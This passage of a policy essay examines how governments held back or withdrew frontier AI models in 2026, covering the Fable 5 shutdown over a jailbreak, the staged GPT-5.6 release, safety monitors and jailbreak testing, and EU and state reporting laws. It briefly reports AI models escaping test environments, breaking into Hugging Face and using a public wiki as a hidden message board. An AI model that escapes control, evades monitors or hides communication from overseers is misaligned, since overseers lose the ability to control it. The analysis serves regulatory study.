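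Sources differ by a day on how long the shutdown lasted. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days, up to when the government lifted the controls. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* gives 19, up to when Fable 5 returned. Approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

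### What the government accepted

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick told Anthropic he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His department had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands. Lutnick also cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He listed the approved organisations in an annex and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

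The only publicly known change to Mythos 5 was to its list of users. That makes some sense, because Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5's partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The risk depended on who the partners were, and Semafor reported American concern that some had close links to China.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 also has a new classifier, an automated system that checks what users ask for and what the model produces. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8 instead, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

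Lutnick explained in a letter, which Reuters saw, why he lifted the controls. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if the company broke its promises.

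It is hard to see why this evidence was enough. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the new classifier removed little danger, because an attacker could use another model. If the government was right that the bypass was serious, blocking one technique gives little assurance against others. None of the three reported promises required Anthropic to check its users' nationality, although foreign access was the legal ground for the shutdown.

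Much of what Anthropic offered concerned later models. It promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for government research. These may be useful, but they could not make Fable 5 safer in June. A regulator with no published conditions for ending a hold can ask for concessions that have little to do with the original problem, and a company losing sales every day has good reason to agree.

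### The security case for acting

Anthropic says the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. A trusted company found a way past the safeguards within three days of the launch, and officials could not immediately know what else the same method might unlock or who else had found it.

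Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claims that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision in Congress in July. He testified that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

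Anthropic had also helped make the case for strict controls by earlier holding Mythos back as too dangerous for wide release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who wrote that a company that keeps calling its product a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

A short emergency stop can be reasonable before all the facts are known. Waiting for a successful attack on a bank or a power grid would mean acting too late, and a company can switch a hosted model back on if the alarm proves false. But officials could have checked Anthropic's main factual claim fairly quickly by giving the same task to other models. If they did, they never published the results. They also took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could do the same things.

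The standard also cannot have been that a model must resist every jailbreak, because no model would meet it. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that no developer could currently achieve it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four members of Congress asked the department whether the capability was unique to these models and whether officials had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked who would decide on restoring access, and by what criteria.

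### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export-control bureau tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. He cited a rule about technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

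Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two aspects of the export controls as new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Fable 5's users sent requests to Anthropic's servers and received answers, but never received the model's weights.

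Rozenshtein, a law professor, still thought the order had a plausible legal basis. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers about cyberattacks. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. It also cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government might argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but the rules already exempt some software that people can reverse-engineer with effort.

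The critics have the stronger argument on remote access. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of use, which suggests its members thought existing law was inadequate. No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit after Anthropic restored access. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore not know whether the letter is lawful.

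The letter also received little internal review. Kessler said that it had not gone through the process in which the State, Defense and Energy departments examine licence applications, and that it did not have to.

### Withdrawal compared with prior consent

The shutdown worked as a hold point, much like a halt ordered by ONR. Anthropic could not restore the models until an official agreed, and without a reply they would have stayed off indefinitely. Lutnick's phrase "appropriate safeguards" is no vaguer than ONR's "adequate". But a nuclear operator knows the licence conditions beforehand, and ONR published its reasons for releasing the Hinkley Point C raft, whereas Lutnick's letters became public only because journalists obtained them.

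Anthropic had no formal hearing. It talked to officials for hours on 12 June, but said that day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Under prior consent, the developer would normally have to produce a safety case before anyone depended on the model. Here, Commerce acted first, and Anthropic had to secure the model's return after its customers had already been cut off.

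Those customers included Americans whom the order did not cover. Legion LegalTech used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Companies and governments using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems also lost access, which may have helped attackers. Some European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason to build up their own AI industry.

The 18-day shutdown did less damage than it might have because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and most users could return to Opus 4.8. It would have been far more disruptive if Commerce had acted a year later, after companies had built products around the model. A regulator that expects to find problems soon after launch therefore has a reason to keep early access narrow.

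Prior consent would have spared users the interruption only if somebody had found the problem before launch. Government testers had examined Fable 5 by then and, if the source close to Anthropic is right, approved it, so they might well have given formal consent too. Vogtle's turbine fault also appeared only after the NRC had found that the plant met every criterion. A regulator with power over release would still need a way to stop a model afterwards, though it would probably have to do so less often.

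Using that power without rules can undermine voluntary testing. The Brennan Center noted that Commerce had acted before the executive order's testing process could begin. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing and still lost its product, which gives other developers less reason to take part. Kessler drew the opposite lesson, telling Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Disputes over whether the government's actions amounted to de facto licensing soon spread to OpenAI's next model.

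The lack of a standard also made it impossible to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a judge struck down the label in August. Sacks denied any connection between this dispute and the export order, Fortune (2026) reported, but the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rasser argues that the process was faulty even if the government's technical case was sound, because officials had no trusted way to test one company's claim about another.

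### Proposals for an orderly power

Anthropic does not object to the power itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, and that the process should protect against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and procedure into law. Several bills now contain their own emergency powers.

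The Atlantic Council has the most detailed plan for withdrawal. The government would publish which capabilities trigger a review, how it distinguishes a fault that a company can patch from a national emergency, what notice it must give, and how to appeal. CAISI would assess the model, and the export-control bureau could restrict it only on CAISI's written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

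The expiry rule reverses the nuclear default, since the model would return if officials did nothing. That is fairer to users who already depend on it, but a dangerous model might return before an understaffed CAISI finished testing it. The Atlantic Council itself calls CAISI underfunded. The rule would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which ended well within 30 days, but a quick enough appeal might have.

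Its evidential test is too strict. The government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it could suspend public access. For a newly found jailbreak, the aim is to act before anyone has used it to cause broad harm. A better test would be whether the technique gives attackers a serious new ability and how soon they could use it.

Anthropic is drafting a scale along those lines with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same work. But Anthropic proposed the scale after losing access to its own product, and the first criterion matches its main argument against the order. A regulator could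 use the scale only if it did the scoring itself.

Rasser proposes creating an agency by law that would review every developer in the same way and use emergency remedies proportionate to the problem. For Fable 5, a smaller remedy than a full shutdown was available. Its software already diverted suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so officials could have asked Anthropic to divert all cybersecurity requests while they tested Amazon's findings. Users would have lost only one function for a few days. If the tests had shown a much wider bypass, the government could still have ordered a full shutdown.

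## Expanded access: GPT-5.6 and the unpublished US framework

Within two weeks of the Fable 5 shutdown, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June 2026, but it gave about 20 companies access that day and released the model to the public on 9 July. No law required the delay, but for those 13 days OpenAI acted much like a company that needs a regulator's consent.

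### Thirteen days with 20 companies

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

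OpenAI agreed to the limit as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, but objected in public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the choice of partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described case-by-case approval. Merely sending officials a list would have been notification, but if they could reject a partner, OpenAI needed their consent for each one.

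Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026) reports that CAISI tested the model during the preview while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' source confirmed on 7 July that OpenAI had the go-ahead, and OpenAI announced the public launch that night. Axios did not report what CAISI tested or found.

OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards, at the start of the preview and another at the public launch. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, it judged them sufficient for general release.

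Some measurements hardly changed between the June and July cards. The scores for how often the models themselves refuse dangerous biology requests are identical, which suggests that OpenAI did not retrain the models during the preview. In a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity cases, the automated monitors caught 81.6% of high-risk activity in June and 80.6% in July.

The July card adds the results of outside attacks on the safeguards. Four private organisations had been looking for universal jailbreaks since 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before the public launch. Britain's AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity work in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific techniques AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

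OpenAI responded to the remaining risk with cautious safeguards. Its July card reports that the safeguards on Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. When they blocked a harmless request, the user could retry it with a weaker model.

This decision is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Fable 5. The Commerce Department forced that model off the market over a much narrower bypass, whereas GPT-5.6 went on general sale after British government testers had repeatedly found universal bypasses. There may have been good reasons for the difference. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and the exact wording of its policies, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI had also worked on the reported jailbreaks before the launch, and it judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws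 than at carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. But officials have published no standard that would show whether any of these reasons determined the outcome.

The evidence that GPT-5.6 needed special treatment was also mixed. In AISI's tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But the security company Irregular rated Sol's offensive abilities as level with or slightly above those of GPT-5.5, which was already in use.

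OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Twenty trusted companies can soon report that a filter is blocking ordinary coding, but they reveal much less about how well the safeguards stop attackers unless they deliberately try to get past them, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

The preview also did not restrict what OpenAI did with the model internally. Officials were deciding whether it was safe to give the model to outsiders, while the more urgent danger was in OpenAI's own tests. Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face that month.

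### Limits that developers choose

Anthropic had already restricted access to a model on its own initiative. In April 2026 it announced the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, as it later did with Mythos 5. Anthropic chose the partners and when to widen access, and it could have changed either decision without anyone's permission.

That freedom lets the developer, which knows its model best, respond quickly to a new test result. But a company that sets its own limit can also drop it when a competitor launches something better, and it may favor valuable customers when choosing partners. OpenAI's preview protected against the limit being dropped, because officials had asked for the preview and OpenAI could not safely ignore them. It did little to prevent favoritism, since nobody published the criteria for choosing partners.

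Outsiders cannot always tell who wanted a restriction. OpenAI itself chose to delay Astra in August, although it told the White House. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis while only selected users had access, and it is unclear whether Google or the government wanted that limit.

Even after general release, some users could do more with the model than others. OpenAI's July card describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes some blocks for security professionals who verify their identity. They can use the model for work such as analysing malware and checking software patches. A similar programme serves biology research organisations. OpenAI still monitors members of both programmes and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

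OpenAI decides who qualifies for expanded access, much as Southern Nuclear decided when to move from one power plateau to the next at Vogtle. A regulator that had to consent to every new member would be overwhelmed. It could more sensibly approve each tier's admission rules and the safeguards relaxed for its members, and require new consent only when the developer wanted to loosen either.

### A framework few people have read

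OpenAI executives said at the preview's launch that the voluntary framework promised in Trump's June order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, so the handling of GPT-5.6 may be a fair guide to how it works.

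The White House has not published the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about a 4 August meeting with companies, especially as reported that day in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their accounts and the June order only partly answer the six questions that apply to any hold.

| Question | Reported answer | What the public does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which step has to wait? | Release of a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art or as a national security risk |
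| Who decides? | The NSA director decides which models are covered, and officials from several agencies take part in the review. | Who can declare a review finished |
| On what evidence? | A classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and tests on a model close to release | Whether the developer has to submit anything like a safety case |
| By what standard? | A classified threshold for coverage | What result would make a model safe enough to release |
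| Within what time? | Up to 30 days | Whether officials can ask for longer |
| What happens on expiry? | The developer can apparently go ahead, because the scheme is voluntary. | What officials would do if they still objected |

The reported restrictions on using a model during review could affect developers more than the delay itself. The model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If she is right, a review before release would also restrict internal use for up to a month and could slow research on later models.

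Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That lets testers attack the safeguards the public will encounter. But the review would then come after most internal testing, too late to prevent incidents like those of July.

The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. The risk of misuse suggests doing the opposite, because nobody can recall an open model after release. As Nolan notes, the exclusion covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. A voluntary American review would have little influence over Chinese companies, but that does not explain why American developers of open models should be exempt.

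Only a few companies helped shape the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Others, including Meta and Nvidia, attended the August meeting. A White House official defended the secrecy, telling Axios that the government does not have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

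In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warned that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

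The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. If the tasks became public, developers could train models on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the government. These reasons do not apply to the deadline, the list of reviewers or a company's right to appeal.

### Auditors by 31 December

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

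The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is implementing the accord. It began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

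The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably apply.

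External auditors could still be useful because they could watch a developer all year and might notice problems in internal testing, while a review before release lasts at most a month. But the reported terms don't let an auditor stop a training run or a release, and the company chooses the auditor. At Hinkley Point C, NNB had an assurance team and a safety committee to check its work, but it still needed ONR's permission to continue.

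The auditors could become part of a real hold if a company promised not to release a model without their approval, or if the government required their report before a launch. Otherwise, the company can release the model even if the audit is critical.

### Whether this is licensing

The White House denies that it licenses models. After Axios reported that OpenAI had the "green light", an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases belong entirely to the companies. The June order rules out using its framework as a mandatory licence. OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the Fable 5 shutdown.

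Critics on the right did not believe the denial. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created "de facto involuntary licensing". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration's approach seemed likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. On the left, the Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepted that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer.

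For GPT-5.6, the critics are closer to the truth. Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability. After the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI could see the risk of refusing even without a threat from officials.

Officials influenced when one model could reach more people, which is closer to consent for a single step than to licensing. They did not certify OpenAI as a company fit to release models. OpenAI would have no assurance about its next model, and neither would a competitor with similar safeguards.

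The informality also makes the arrangement hard to challenge. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute. But if a company agrees to a request, there may be no order for a court to review. A developer that believed officials were treating it unfairly would have to refuse a request and see how they responded. If it released a covered model without a review and the government took no action, that would be good evidence for the White House's account.

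Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back a company whose competitor has investment from the president's family. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But people outside the government cannot easily rule out such favouritism unless they know how officials choose trusted partners and decide when a review is over.

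Early access can also be worth a lot of money. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that participation becomes a competitive asset because the government has a role in choosing partners. The threshold is classified, so a developer has to ask officials whether its model is covered. The largest companies already have regular contact with those officials, and three of these companies saw the rules in draft.

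It is less clear that the framework will protect the largest companies from competition. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. But companies whose models fall outside the framework can release them without waiting, which may help them catch up. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors in the same way. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 was probably too short to affect domestic or Chinese competition much, but a full 30-day review of every leading model could matter more, especially if developers' own staff also had to stop using the model under review.

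## Reports without consent: the European Union, California and New York

The White House persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, although no law required the company to wait. By contrast, laws in the European Union and several American states require developers to tell the authorities a good deal about their most powerful models, but a developer that has filed its report can go ahead without waiting for a reply.

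### What developers must tell Brussels

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to count. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before training ends, but the run does not have to stop.

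Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way.

Signatories must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin is left, and what would make that reasoning fail. Reports from any outside evaluators must be included.

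This is close to a safety case. Signatories also promise to proceed only if they have judged the risks acceptable, so each releases its own hold point. NNB's internal panel would have had the same role at Hinkley Point C if ONR had not existed.

The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. If the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim report with its main reasons for going ahead, it may send the full version up to 15 business days later. Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026, so the extended deadline would have been 30 June, the day the US government lifted its export controls. A government could therefore restrict a released model by emergency order and lift the order before the AI Office had seen the full evidence.

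The duties continue after release. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must repeat the risk assessment before a significant update, so the Code covers some cases of expanded access. They must also report serious incidents. BCLP, another law firm, gives the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

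### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the powers it gained that day. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Before giving such an order it would normally hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose one for a misleading answer to a request for information.

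The EU later amended the Act to postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 developers. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

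The first real test concerns the models that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

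By then, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer that needs a regulator's consent has a strong reason to answer fully and quickly, because its project is on hold. Here the developers could continue their work while the regulator waited for better answers.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that this leaves the Commission with no power over testing before release. Stanciuc's report gives the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers begin at about the same point as a hold on external release, which is too late to cover the most dangerous tests.

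Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can draw on other bodies, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by 10 September had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. But both models were already in use, and neither company had to wait for the results.

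### California's three documents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The act requires large developers to produce three main documents.

They must publish a framework that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the framework must cover risks from internal use as well as release. Developers must also "implement, and comply with" the framework, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

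That last duty gives a company's own hold points some legal force. A company that commits in its framework to a safety review before internal use breaks state law if it skips the review. But it can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes any material change within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, well below the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the July incident.

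The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. It includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). A system card with the same information meets the requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). For companies that already publish one, the law therefore adds little at release beyond making materially false statements about catastrophic risk illegal.

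The third is the summary of risks from internal use, which developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The ten weeks between OpenAI's first warning sign and its public disclosure could have fallen entirely between two quarterly summaries.

Outsiders cannot judge how useful the summaries are. Developers submit them confidentially, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to Plural's digest of the bill.

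### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, closely follow California's model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them as of mid-2026, when the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 but the governor had not yet signed it.

| Rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
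| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Independent audit of large developers | Not required by SB 53 | Not required | Required |
| Regular filings on ownership | Not required | Required | Required |

The shorter deadlines apply only if an event counts as an incident. Under the state laws, most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property. A model that deceives its developer to escape control can also count. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed private data and credentials but injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report a similar event.

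New York came closest to restricting release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments then removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Even with the ban, New York would not have had a hold point, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and the state could have disputed that judgement only by going to court. The threat of a lawsuit might still have given a company with poor evidence a more direct reason to hesitate than a duty to publish a report does.

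### Independent tests and emergency shutdowns

California may soon go further. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger rules and revived the "kill switch" proposal from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises measures under which the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Developers would need independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement,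 in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Two laws that Newsom had recently signed would provide some of the structures needed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Newsom's announcement calls for independent tests throughout a model's life but does not specify whether they would be hold points, which a developer would have to pass before starting the next stage. If developers could continue work while the testers wrote up a bad result, California would get better reports, but developers would still not need consent to proceed. The legislature would need to settle this in a bill.

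The shutdown power is easier to interpret. It would be a withdrawal power, and the Fable 5 case shows why its details matter. California would need to specify who can give the order, on what evidence, and how a developer gets its model back. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) carries reactions released by the governor's office. In one, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. He also described its measure on self-improvement as a ban, whereas the governor's office describes a power to impose a cap. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, but a draft bill in Congress would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

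### Whether reporting is enough

The best case for reporting is that governments do not yet know enough to decide what to forbid. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, call this an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and makes them disclose enough for officials to check. (Members of the writing group have since joined Anthropic and the state office that receives the reports.)

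Vogtle gives this argument some support, because the NRC had to keep amending the licences even for a reactor design it had already certified.

Reporting may also provide much of the safety benefit of a hold. A developer that must justify a release in writing has to run the tests and think about the results, whether or not an official reads them before the release. At Hinkley Point C, NNB's own review of the raft took far longer than ONR's formal decision. If most of the benefit comes from the preparation, a government could require it without making developers wait for consent.

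But NNB knew when it prepared so thoroughly that ONR could refuse consent. An AI developer that submits a thin report to the European Commission, or publishes one in California, can release its model the same day. The risk of a fine or a critical letter from the authorities later gives it less reason to do the work well.

Results from the first year are mixed. The AI Office has obtained information from developers that had little contact with it before, and SB 53 has become a model for other states. The results on incidents are worse. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

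In a similar case in September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had an incident report. Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

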